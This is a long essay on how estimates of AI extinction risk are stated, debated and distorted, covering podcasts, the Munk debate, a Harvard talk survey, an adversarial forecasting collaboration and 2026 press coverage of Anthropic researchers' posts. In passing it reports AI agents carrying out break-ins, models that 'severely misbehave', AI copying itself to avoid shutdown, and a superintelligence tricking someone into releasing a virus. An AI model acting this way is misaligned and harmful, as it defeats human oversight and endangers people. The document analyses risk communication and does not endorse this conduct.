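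These studies are about how people produce probabilities. A campaigner also needs to know how listeners interpret them, which she could test cheaply. She could give randomly assigned groups the same short statement with "10%", "one in ten" or "a serious possibility" in it, then ask them to explain the claim in their own words. Another group could read that the figure is a rough guess, to test whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust in the speaker. Until she has results, it seems sensible to give both the number and a plain phrase for it. It also seems sensible to be careful with comparisons, because 10% looks huge next to the chance of being struck by lightning but reassuring next to Yudkowsky's higher figure.

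The researcher who gave the 60%, 40% and 50% estimates could state her full view like this: "I think there is about a 12% chance, roughly one in eight, that AI kills everyone within the next ten years if companies and governments carry on much as they are now. I based that on guesses about how soon superintelligence will arrive, whether we lose control of it and whether anyone survives that, not on a count of past cases. Another year of evidence could easily move me to 3% or 30%."

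## Interviews, talks and debates

The researcher's full answer takes about half a minute to say aloud. She can finish it in a lecture, but a television presenter may well interrupt after the first number. What an audience hears depends partly on who chooses the questions, how long answers can be and who edits the recording.

| Format | Who chooses the questions | How long an answer can run | Who edits |
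|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast interview | The presenter | Often less than half a minute | The broadcaster, unless it is live |
| Long podcast | The host | Several minutes | The host, often lightly |
| Lecture | The speaker, until the audience's turn | The whole talk | Nobody, for people in the room |
| Moderated conversation | The moderator | A few minutes | Nobody, for people in the room |
| Formal debate | The organisers set the motion, and opponents challenge each other | A fixed turn, such as six minutes | Nobody, for people in the room |

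A long podcast gives guests the most time to explain their reasons and answer questions about them. Even so, Shapira explained in *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!* that he needs the full two hours of a *Doom Debates* episode to establish what his guest thinks before he can say why he disagrees. He estimates that more than half of what he says in a debate restates the guest's position and spells out its implications, so that the guest can correct him. A five-minute interview is therefore unlikely to get much beyond the guest's conclusion.

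Speakers can benefit from giving up control of the editing. Katja Grace of AI Impacts had kept putting off making a short version of her case that AI is an existential risk. Ben Bradford, a journalist at the American broadcaster NPR, made one for her, a 39-minute podcast, and she was thrilled with it. An editor who has understood an argument may be better at shortening it than the specialist, who knows what each cut leaves out.

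Shapira divides the case for a high p(doom) into a series of claims he calls the Doom Train. They include that superintelligence could arrive soon, that it could be far more capable than any human, that it would not become moral just by being intelligent, and that people will struggle to control it. He asks sceptics where they get off, meaning which claim they reject. Steven Zuber, who co-hosts the podcast on which Shapira described this, used to give people the full argument at parties and now asks which part they doubt. A guest facing a sceptical interviewer can do the same and spend her few minutes on the claim the interviewer rejects. Zuber's co-host, Eneasz Brodski, finds it tiring when an episode goes through every claim and would rather concentrate on the guest's one or two main objections.

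Shapira practised for his debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who doubts that superintelligence will arrive soon, by arguing Hanson's side against somebody else. He also thinks that people in his community hedge too much, and would rather say something short and slightly imprecise than something exact that nobody can follow. This is a good reason to cut phrases such as "it is possible that" and "in some sense", but not conditions such as "if nobody regulates it", because removing a condition changes the claim.

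### Opening with a p(doom)

Shapira asks his guests for a p(doom) within the first few minutes. According to the timestamps for Doom Debates, he asked the economist Noah Smith a little over three minutes into the episode of 5 January 2026. On 17 February he asked the political commentator Destiny just before the three-minute mark, although the programme notes describe Destiny as having been agnostic about whether AI will end humanity.

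Asking a guest for his P(Doom) quickly shows the host and the audience how far apart the two people are. But the guest has to commit to a number in public before anybody has said what counts as doom, and a guest without a settled view has to make up a number on the spot. He may then spend the next hour defending it. Destiny's episode is titled "Destiny Raises His P(Doom) At The End", which presents a change in an improvised number as the most important part of the conversation. After an hour of argument, a guest also knows whether a higher or lower number would please the host.

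Such changes are rare. Shapira said in 2025 that his guests usually don't change their estimates at all, and called one whose estimate rose by five percentage points his greatest victory. That was probably the guest of *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, who had published an estimate of 3.38% along with his reasons and ended at 8%. "Five points" understates the change, because his odds more than doubled, from about 1 to 29 to about 1 to 12. He had built the estimate from separate factors and could revise them during the conversation, so viewers could see which of the host's arguments had worked. That would have been much harder to tell if he had only said he felt more worried.

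A speaker who expects to be asked for a probability has three reasonable ways to answer. One is to give the number and its conditions in the same sentence: "About 12% that AI kills everyone within ten years, if companies carry on as they are." This takes only a few seconds, so it suits live television. It is also the hardest of the three to misquote by accident, though someone can still cut the conditions.

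An interviewee can give a range, such as 3% to 30%, which better reflects how little she knows. But an interviewer may repeat only the end that makes the better story, and a range needs its conditions stated as much as a single figure does. At a debate in Toronto in June 2023, Yoshua Bengio mentioned an estimate of 10% to 50%. A viewer who admired him reported it in an online summary as his probability of an existential catastrophe. Bengio explained in the comments that the estimate was about superhuman AI, and that he had got it by asking researchers at a workshop to raise their hands.

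Or she can start with her reasons: "Companies are racing to build something smarter than us, and nobody knows how to make sure it does what we want. I'd say there's about a one in eight chance that it kills everyone within ten years." This is probably the best answer on a long podcast, since the host can question her reasons instead of the number. On television she may be cut off before she gives the number, and a presenter who wanted one may think she is dodging. If she refuses to give a number at all, viewers may guess one for her. Melanie Mitchell declined to give one in Toronto, and the same viewer felt sure that hers would have been below one in 100 million.

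### What Lex Fridman's guests disagree about

Comparing two guests' numerical estimates can show that they disagree, but not why. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) looks for the reasons for disagreement in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, which usually last two to three hours. The study first appeared in December 2025, and the revised version of September 2026 covers almost all of the first 493 episodes, released between April 2018 and March 2026.

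Two language models separately summarised what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI, then broke the guest's arguments into conclusions and the premises supporting them. A third model compared their work and made the final choice. The models labelled each premise as a fact about the present or past, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement. They also added any premise that an argument needed but the guest had not stated. This produced 1,943 conclusions.

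On existential risk, 87 of the conclusions were optimistic and 106 were pessimistic. The models compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different person, and judged that 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs contradicted each other. They looked for clashing premises within those pairs, and separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if the two people settled another disagreement. They did the same for AI's effect on jobs, with fewer conclusions.

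The table shows the share of root disagreements that were about each type of premise. The figure in brackets is the share expected if people disagreed about each type in proportion to how often they used it.

| Type of premise | Existential risk | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) |
| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) |
| Fact | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) |
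| Value judgement | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements on existential risk are about causes or forecasts. Guests state many facts but rarely disagree about them, and they disagree about values even less often.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gave opposing views in separate interviews. LeCun argued that every technology has led to countermeasures, and that a personal AI assistant will filter out other systems' attempts to manipulate its owner, much as a spam filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy compared controlling a superintelligence forever to building a perpetual motion machine, because control would require enormously complex software to run without a single bug for a century or more. Both consider extinction unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety work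 to keep up, whether other AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures is relevant to a disaster that allows no second attempt.

Value judgements accounted for a third of the disagreement in the debate about AI companions, more than in other debates, because the guests argued over whether a relationship with a machine is worth having even if it makes people less lonely. But the sample was small, and the difference was not statistically significant.

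Two reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments, found none invented and had no reservations about 196. This supports the extraction, but the central finding also depends on how the models matched and classified the clashes. Guests leave value judgements unstated more often than any other type of premise, so the models had to reconstruct 42.5% of them. Koçak and colleagues point out that the Forecasting Research Institute reached the same conclusion when it brought disagreeing experts together for weeks, which gave them plenty of time to voice unstated values.

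The choice of question probably matters more. Hardly anybody is in favour of extinction, so people arguing about whether AI will cause it have little reason to argue about values. But two people who both put the risk at 5% could still disagree about whether it is worth taking for the sake of new medicines, and about who is entitled to take it. The study's comparison of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with the investor Ray Dalio is slight evidence of this. They agree that AI will eliminate jobs, but two of their four root disagreements concern values, including whether a change that is good on average still calls for urgent help for those it harms. When the subject is the size of the risk, an interviewer can therefore expect to learn more from a question about causes, such as "Would we get a second chance?", than from one about values, such as "Don't you care about progress?" Questions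 about values become unavoidable once the conversation turns to what governments should do.

### A talk at Harvard

Nate Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard on 11 March 2026, and the organisers surveyed the audience before and after. He talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. One was that language models may understand human goals better because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

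About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after surveys of 89 of them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that these 89 people's mean estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Estimates rose for 29 people, fell for 6 and stayed the same for 54. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. People also became slightly more confident in their estimates, by 0.3 points on a five-point scale.

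The result varied with how much people said they had already heard about the subject. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

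The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and the results include only half of the audience. People who were bored or annoyed may have been less likely to fill in the second survey. Those who did had just listened to Soares for an hour and could easily guess which answer he hoped for. The survey was anonymous, which reduces the pressure to please him but doesn't remove it.

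There was also no control group, so nobody knows how much of the rise would have happened without Soares's arguments. A group that heard a sceptic such as Mitchell would have been especially useful. If her audience had moved down by six points, the most likely explanation would be that people tend to move towards whoever they have just heard.

Soares co-wrote the study of his own talk with Kestin, who questioned him. They disclose this and most of the other limitations. Their data could be accurate, but someone with no stake in the result might have been slower to call higher confidence evidence of genuine "belief updating", because a fluent speaker can make people more confident without giving them good reasons.

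The pattern by familiarity is more interesting than the average, since newcomers and experts attended the same event. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to make use of the counterarguments. Another possible explanation is that the experts had already heard the arguments. With only ten experts, the result is also compatible with their being no different from others who had heard a great deal about the subject. If each expert had the same 22% chance of moving up as that group, there would be about a one in twelve chance that none of the ten did.

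The survey asked about familiarity only after the event. A person who has just heard several surprising arguments may decide that she knew only "a little" before, while someone whose mind was unchanged may remember having known plenty. This could produce part of the pattern. Asking the question as people arrived would have avoided the problem without extra work.

### The Munk Debate

Munk Debates, a Canadian series that asks its audience to vote before and after each debate, organised the 2023 Toronto debate. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it, and LeCun and Mitchell argued against. Each gave a six-minute opening statement and a short rebuttal. About 40 minutes of open discussion followed, then closing statements.

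Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The electronic voting failed at the end, so the organisers asked people to vote by email. In *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, von Wendt first reported a final result of 61% to 39%, but the official figures were 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records this as a swing of three points and a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

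Munk Debates (2023) also posted a press summary which concluded that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but the results don't show this. If 10% of the people on each side had changed their minds, 6.7% of the audience would have stopped supporting the motion and 3.3% would have started. Support would have fallen to 63.6%, which rounds to the official 64%. The two teams would have been equally good at persuading their opponents' supporters, and LeCun and Mitchell would have won only because they had twice as many people to convert.

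This advantage exists in any debate that awards victory to the side with the bigger gain. According to Econlib, someone defending a position nobody holds at the start cannot lose, and starting with an unpopular position is one of the best predictors of winning. An analysis published by Open to Debate, an American series formerly called Intelligence Squared US, found in 119 debates that positions popular at the start tended to lose support, especially on science and technology. The winning side gained 10.3 points on average, and the median gain in science and technology debates was 15.3, so the shift in the Toronto audience was very small by comparison.

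Many debates also let people vote "undecided", which makes a swing even harder to interpret. Open to Debate's *Thoughts From The Lectern* describes a debate in which 8% of the audience switched from "for" to "against" and another 8% switched the other way. The undecided share fell from 28% to 6%, and the side that won most of those people won the debate. Marginal Revolution's *Debating Economics* (2009) expresses doubt that so many people really are undecided. About 30% of the audience at one debate claimed to have no view on whether it is wrong to pay for sex. If people hide their opinion at the start to seem fair-minded, some of the apparent persuasion only reveals what they already thought.

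Still, the votes are related to what debaters say. *Winning on the Merits* (2017) describes a model that predicted the winners of 118 debates from the content and style of what debaters said, with 73.7% accuracy. *Conversational flow in Oxford-style debates* (2016) examined 108 debates and found that winners engaged more with their opponents' points. Both studies are about what wins votes, though, and unsound arguments can win them too.

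The 2026 paper *This House Debates AI* has the same difficulty. A language model took part in 100 written debates against 20 experienced human debaters, and five people rated each debate. The raters' own opinions tended to move towards the side they thought had won. The better argument may have persuaded them, or they may have named as winner the side they had come to agree with.

Viewers of the debate disagreed about who had argued better. Von Wendt, who openly favoured Bengio and Tegmark, thought they had far stronger arguments but were harder to follow than their opponents, who could say that people have always been afraid of technology. He also suspected that LeCun had benefited from looking moderate beside Mitchell, since LeCun conceded that superintelligence was possible while she dismissed the whole idea as ungrounded speculation. He wondered whether Bengio would have done better with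 Yudkowsky beside him. A commenter replied that LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points by far, but that he had still moved slightly towards Bengio because he already knew his own side's arguments and Bengio's were new to him.

His reaction shows that people can think one side argued better and still move towards the other. Speakers can learn more from the replies that nobody made that evening. For example, Mitchell said that a superintelligent system would be clever enough not to misinterpret what people want. As another commenter pointed out, Bengio and Tegmark could have taken about ten seconds to agree and add that understanding people's wishes is different from caring about them.

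### Eight weeks of argument

One evening may be too short for a debate about AI risk. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people concerned about AI, all experts in the subject, and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks they read, wrote to one another and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

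In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Argument was not always the reason for the fall, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had given the risk more attention since the release of GPT-4.

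Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would be better than humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. They disagreed about how long AI would then take to leave humans far behind, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. As in the podcast study, the disagreements were mostly about causes and forecasts. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this by 2450.

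The two groups disagreed because they trusted different kinds of evidence. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Discussion is unlikely to settle which is the better guide.

The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Sceptics in particular wanted demonstrations rather than theory. The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 are closer to a demonstration than anything available in 2023, so asking the same 22 people again would be worthwhile.

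The two results fit together if a good explanation can influence people who don't yet have a position, while those who do have already heard most of what an opponent can tell them. The Harvard attendees who moved most had heard little about the subject, whereas the institute had picked people because they disagreed strongly, and many of them had thought about it for years. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation for why the institute's earlier tournament also failed to bring the sides together. They suspect that people forecasting the distant future look for evidence that confirms their views, because nobody will be able to embarrass them with the outcome.

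Participants in the exchange agreed on some points. Several sceptics found their own risk estimates worryingly high. One said that 1% is a high risk, and another said that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying calls for the same policies as a 25% chance. A moderator might learn more by asking two opponents which laws they would both support than by asking for their probabilities.

### Whether researchers should debate

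Shapira accepts that if experts hardly ever persuade each other, the point of a public debate has to be its effect on the audience. In *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?*, a 2026 appeal for donations, he argues that well-known people make weak claims on friendly programmes where nobody challenges them. He thinks someone should answer those claims, and he does so on his show even when the person refuses to appear. He also wants the public to see that prominent people take the question seriously enough to argue about it. At the time, the show had more than 20,000 hours of viewing a month on YouTube.

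His conversation with Zuber and Brodski turned to the public debates about atheism in the 2000s. Brodski, a former believer, said that changing his mind had taken months and that no single conversation had done it. He still thought that the debates, which people watched as entertainment, had helped make atheism acceptable over time. This may be true, but religious belief was declining in many countries for other reasons, and none of the three offered evidence that the debates had contributed.

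There are good reasons to refuse a debate. Giving both sides equal time when one has far better evidence can make a settled question look open. One reader of Overcoming Bias, a blog that discussed debate votes, worried that if audiences drift towards an even split whatever the merits, a series of debates could lead them away from the truth. Another suggested that people leave debates confused and answer according to whichever arguments they still remember. Debates also reward quick replies and a confident manner, which have little to do with research ability. Shapira himself complains that most of his guests defend their egos and won't reveal what would change their minds.

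How these objections affect each side depends on the audience. In Toronto most people already thought AI was a threat, so the drift favoured the sceptics. With an audience that finds the idea absurd, it would favour those who warn about AI. The equal-time objection is also weaker for AI than for the question of whether vaccines cause autism, because eminent researchers disagree about the risk of extinction. Bengio and LeCun were credible before they debated, so not wanting to give the other side credibility is a weak reason to refuse to debate either of them.

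Organisers have tried to make debates less of a contest. At a conference in Berkeley on 6 June 2026, recorded for *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?*, Shapira defended three claims against a series of challengers, and the audience voted on when to replace each challenger. This let viewers hear many objections instead of one opponent's favourites. But the votes measured how long people wanted to listen to a challenger, so they can't show whether anyone's opinion changed.

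*There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk* proposes that a leading safety researcher and a prominent sceptic work in public towards a shared belief. Judging by the eight-week collaboration in 2023, they would probably not reach one. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* suggests this would be normal, since only about a third of the scholars it surveyed from such projects in other fields reported a clear change of belief. The pair could still publish a list of their disagreements, with the evidence each would accept on every point. A television presenter with five minutes could then pick one item and ask both of them about it.

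## How excerpts lose their reasoning

Other people decide which of a speaker's words to pass on. Reporters pick a sentence for the headline, users post screenshots, and commentators paraphrase. In September 2026, they did this within days to a few posts by researchers on X. Several outlets also printed the posts nearly in full, so anyone can compare the original wording with what the public read.

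### The original posts

Coxon announced his resignation in a thread on the night of 8 September. Calcalistech, an Israeli technology site, quoted most of it. Other outlets favoured the sentence saying that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". That sentence describes what his colleagues believe and gives no probability.

Much of the thread explained why people who believe this carry on. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in what was at stake, while those at Anthropic had, but expected everyone else to act irresponsibly and concluded that they had to get there first. He thought nobody should start such a gamble "from a private company's Slack", and that hurrying to make superintelligence safe would require extraordinary confidence that there was no better way. He also proposed slowing down. He thought the Hugging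 Face break-in had made it more realistic for American companies to agree to this, but that stopping a global race might require a sacrifice as large as a temporary ban on making models more capable. He wrote very little about how AI would kill anyone, only that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power and resources.

TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reproduces Hubinger's shorter reply and a follow-up. In the reply, he agreed that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and personally put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence (getting it to act as people intend) and was not clearly on track to have one. In the follow-up, he called the risk from present models low and said he was worried about superintelligence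 that comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. He didn't explain how this worry led to his estimate of more than 10%.

Samuel Marks, who also works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", perhaps in the next few years. As evidence, he wrote that AI models "frequently severely misbehave" and gave the summer's break-ins as an example, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic Insiders Casually Admit AI Could "Kill All Humans"*.

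Only Hubinger gave a probability. The three statements also covered different time periods, and Marks described a broader outcome than extinction. A reporter with room for one headline had a strong incentive to combine the statements.

### Changes in the wording

Axios published the first report within hours, at about six the next morning, Washington time, under a headline with no number in it (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*). Later writers included the number, and several changed it. The headlines on SFist, a San Francisco news site (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*), and Auton AI News (Chen, 2026, *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*) both gave a 10% chance. The story also appeared on KSL, a Utah news site, and in Romanian on Observator News (*Care sunt șansele ca AI să extermine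 omenirea în următorii 10 ani*). The Daily Beast's *AI Insiders Issue Terrifying Warning to All Humanity* summarised all three researchers together. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the data journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026) quoted Hubinger accurately but misstated him a few lines later.

| Source | Version of the estimate | Difference from the post |
|---|---|---|
| Scribner | A "non-zero chance" in the next decade | No size |
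| Observator News | 10% in the next decade | An exact figure instead of a minimum |
| Maxwell | 10%, "without proper safeguards" | An exact figure and a new condition |
| KSL | "Under 10%" over the next decade | The opposite of what Hubinger wrote |
| Shendruk | More than 10% by 2030 | A much shorter period |
| Chen (headline) | 10% by 2030, according to Coxon | The wrong speaker and period |
| The Daily Beast | All three warn of possible extinction by 2030 | Coxon's date for everyone |

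The date 2030 almost certainly comes from Coxon's "end of the decade". It makes a large difference. Counted from September 2026, the next decade runs to September 2036, whereas 2030 ends after about 4.3 years. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would correspond to this chance by the end of 2030:

1 − 0.9^(4.3/10) ≈ 4.4%

Conversely, a 10% risk by the end of 2030 would imply about 22% over the full ten years if the risk were constant. The risk is unlikely to be constant, because Hubinger is worried about a system that nobody has built yet. Unless he expects that system very soon, less of his 10% falls before 2031 than a constant risk would imply. Scripps News, which carried a CNN explainer, avoided the error but opened with the claim that AI could exterminate humanity "within the decade", which readers could take to mean within ten years or by the end of 2030.

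"Non-zero" describes almost any risk, even a one-in-a-billion chance that nobody would have written headlines about. NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns There Is 'Non-Zero Chance' AI Could Kill Everyone* reports that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had used the phrase earlier, so it may have come from him. KSL's "under 10%" looks like a misreading of the ">" sign. Both versions make Hubinger sound less worried than he is, so not every distortion was alarmist.

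Maxwell added the condition "without proper safeguards", which Hubinger did not state. Hubinger put the chance above 10% while believing that his company was trying its best, so his figure presumably allows for whatever safeguards he expects people to build. The added condition seems harmless and may even have been an attempt at caution, but a reader will assume from it that the danger is 10% only if nobody makes an effort, and much lower otherwise.

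Observator News turned a paraphrase of Hubinger into a quotation. The BBC's report, as carried by the Ghanaian site MyJoyOnline, quoted five of his words, "we really do earnestly believe", and finished the sentence in its own words, saying that AI posed a "species-ending risk". The Romanian writer translated the whole sentence and put it all inside quotation marks. The writer also merged the BBC's statement that it had asked Anthropic for comment with its separate statement that Hubinger had not spelled out how people would die, so the article reads as if someone had asked him and he had failed to answer.

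News outlets dropped qualifications from other people's statements too. Paul Christiano, whose probabilities depend heavily on what one assumes, also commented that week. According to Axios, he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and he wrote that most people could die if that happens. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes "Most people could die" without either condition. Its headline also presents this as support for a warning about extinction, which is a different outcome. In the same report, Hinton tells the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate". Zeteo, a left-leaning news site, changed this to "a reasonable estimate", which sounds more like an endorsement.

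Many reporters were careful. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* explained that Anthropic had not officially assigned any probability to extinction, and the BBC put Hubinger's remark about present models in its second paragraph. Chen attributed the estimate to the right man and gave the right period in the summary directly below the headline. The worst errors were in headlines and one-paragraph summaries, so only people who read the article under Chen's headline could have corrected the headline's error.

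### Lists, explainers and rebuttals

Within three days Zeteo had collected posts by Coxon and eight other people who worked at AI companies or had recently left them, and added a sarcastic comment to most. Geoffrey Irving, a former researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had written that people will have to act despite uncertainty. Zeteo commented that he presumably meant gambling all of humanity on a coin toss, though there were no odds in Irving's post. One reader complained that the article had no specifics and asked how AI was going to kill everybody. The reader could hardly have found an answer there, because the article quoted only conclusions, and several of the people quoted had given little else.

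The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, listed the resignation in its public database of AI incidents and hazards. The entry, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), has an AI-written summary that omits Hubinger's probability but keeps his admission that Anthropic has no clear solution for aligning such systems. The admission is arguably the more useful half of his post for an official deciding what to do.

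Journalists writing explainers tried to supply the missing mechanism. For the CNN piece on Scripps News, a reporter asked people who accept the argument how software could kill 8.3 billion people. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggested that a superintelligent system could trick someone into building and releasing a virus. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon professor with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, replied that making a pathogen is like assembling Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole. Soares thought the details did not matter because a system that improves itself would find methods no human has imagined. The explainer was far more informative than the posts. It also showed, as a quoted percentage could not, that the two sides disagree about whether anyone needs to describe the mechanism.

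The computer scientist and author Cal Newport wrote one of the angriest rebuttals, under a title that presented an estimate as a threat (Newport, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*). Newport thought Hubinger was probably referring to AI agents like those behind the summer's break-ins, which run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few safety checks. He recommended that companies stop making such agents more powerful, which he thought would cost them almost no revenue. That may be good advice, but Hubinger had already written in a follow-up that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about future superintelligence. Newport doubts that agents of this kind can become superintelligent, so he answered a claim he finds more plausible than the one Hubinger made. He also accused the researchers of declaring that they had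 no interest in stopping. He quoted Marks's post about extinction but not the one in which Marks wrote that many staff "desperately want to slow down".

Writers who play down the danger can leave out conditions too. In *AI could possibly end humanity*, a *New York Times* article from the same week, Broad and Metz compared AI with other threats. They reported that scientists consider the risk of a pandemic wiping out most human life "low, if not zero", and cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in 30 over a hundred years. One in 30 is not low for a catastrophe of that size. In his book *The Precipice*, Ord gives that figure for engineered pandemics and about one in 10,000 for natural ones. The article is about AI, but it doesn't mention Ord's estimate of one in ten for existential catastrophe from AI.

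### Where the older figures came from

After Hubinger's post, journalists looked for other people's estimates to print beside his. Scribner's list runs from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to LeCun's view that AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Scribner cautioned that people define doom differently, but his article also includes a chart of experts' estimates of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030, with 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for false information. The 12.8% is not an estimate of the chance that false information kills everyone. Shendruk defined p(doom) as the probability of human extinction and listed five well-known people's figures under that definition.

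One of her entries is Dario Amodei, at 10–25%. He gave this range on *The Logan Bartlett Show*, a podcast, in October 2023, as the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. He explicitly included people, organisations and countries misusing AI as well as failures of the models themselves. Scribner's "catastrophic outcome" is a fair summary, and so is the wording in Axios, which Amodei told in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". "Extinction" would not be a fair summary, because a war fought with AI that left most people alive would count towards Amodei's range but not towards Hubinger's estimate. In a table, Hubinger's ">10%" and Amodei's "10–25%" look similar, but Hubinger could easily be the more pessimistic of the two.

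Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, put his p(doom) at between 5% and 50% on a podcast in 2023. That November, OpenAI's board made him interim chief executive for a few days, and people circulated the clip as the opinion of the company's new leader, although his reasons for the estimate had not changed. The range is also so wide that quoting either end alone gives a false impression. Someone who believed the risk was 5% might favour building AI carefully, but almost nobody would favour building it if they believed the risk was 50%.

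Hinton's figure of 10–20% is the hardest to interpret because he has repeated it so often. In a 2025 interview that TechSpot quotes, he regretted having to agree with Elon Musk on "a 10 to 20 percent chance" that AI systems would take over. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the same range for an "AI-driven catastrophe", and Axios gives it for human extinction. Hinton has used the range for more than one of these outcomes, so each report may be right about some interview. That is also a reason to treat the figure as a rough expression of concern. If he gives the same odds for a takeover and for everyone's death, either he thinks the first nearly always leads to the second or he isn't distinguishing them.

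He has been open about this. Scribner reports that on CNN in August 2026 he again gave 10–20% and said that people who estimate such probabilities are making a wild guess and "just giving you their gut feeling". The number shows that a Nobel laureate who helped to invent the technology takes the danger seriously, but listeners who don't hear the remark may think he calculated it. Most of the lists leave the remark out, though it lasts only a few seconds.

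### Why people pass on the number and drop the argument

Coxon's warning was not new, so its content can't explain its reach. Lichtenberg compares it with the resignation of Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with the warning that "the world is in peril". Sharma's post had roughly 1 million views and 5,000 reposts in 48 hours, while Coxon's passed 100 million views within days. Between the two posts, Americans turned against data centres, and by September 64% thought building them rapidly was not a good thing. People who resented the industry already had a reason to share bad news about it.

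Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, compares the earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which the Hugging Face break-in and a run of mathematical discoveries by AI then dried out. He also points to preparation and luck. Coxon had arranged an exclusive with the *Wall Street Journal* before he posted, and an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo on Joe Rogan's podcast came out the same day. Lambert suspects that Coxon asked safety campaigners in group chats to share the thread, which is normal practice, but doubts that anyone involved expected the result.

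X shows people posts that it predicts they will respond to, so early reactions bring more viewers and more reactions. Lichtenberg describes two theories of what follows. In an availability cascade, a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, people find a claim more plausible because they keep encountering it, and so they repeat it. In an information cascade, people stop weighing their own judgement and copy the many others who seem convinced. Either can begin with something as trivial as the time of day and can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the view count is no evidence about whether Coxon was right.

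These theories explain why one post spreads and another doesn't, but not why the percentage spread so widely, given that Coxon's thread had no percentage and Hubinger's reply had far fewer views, about 9.6 million when the BBC first counted. One explanation is that an argument has more parts to lose than a number. Suppose an argument has five steps and each person who retells it has an 80% chance of keeping each step. The chance that all five remain is about 33% after one retelling and 11% after two. The figure "10%" has a single part and fits into a headline. Its outcome, period and conditions are separate parts, and people lose those as easily as the steps of an argument, leaving only the number.

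Hubinger's position also gave the number weight. The software engineer Jake Gold observes that most non-technical people, including journalists, hear "10%" from Anthropic's alignment science lead and assume it is an expert estimate (Gold, 2026, *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*). Hubinger is certainly an expert on how current models misbehave, so his opinion is more interesting than a stranger's. But listeners can't tell from the percentage how far his expertise extends to the fate of humanity over ten years.

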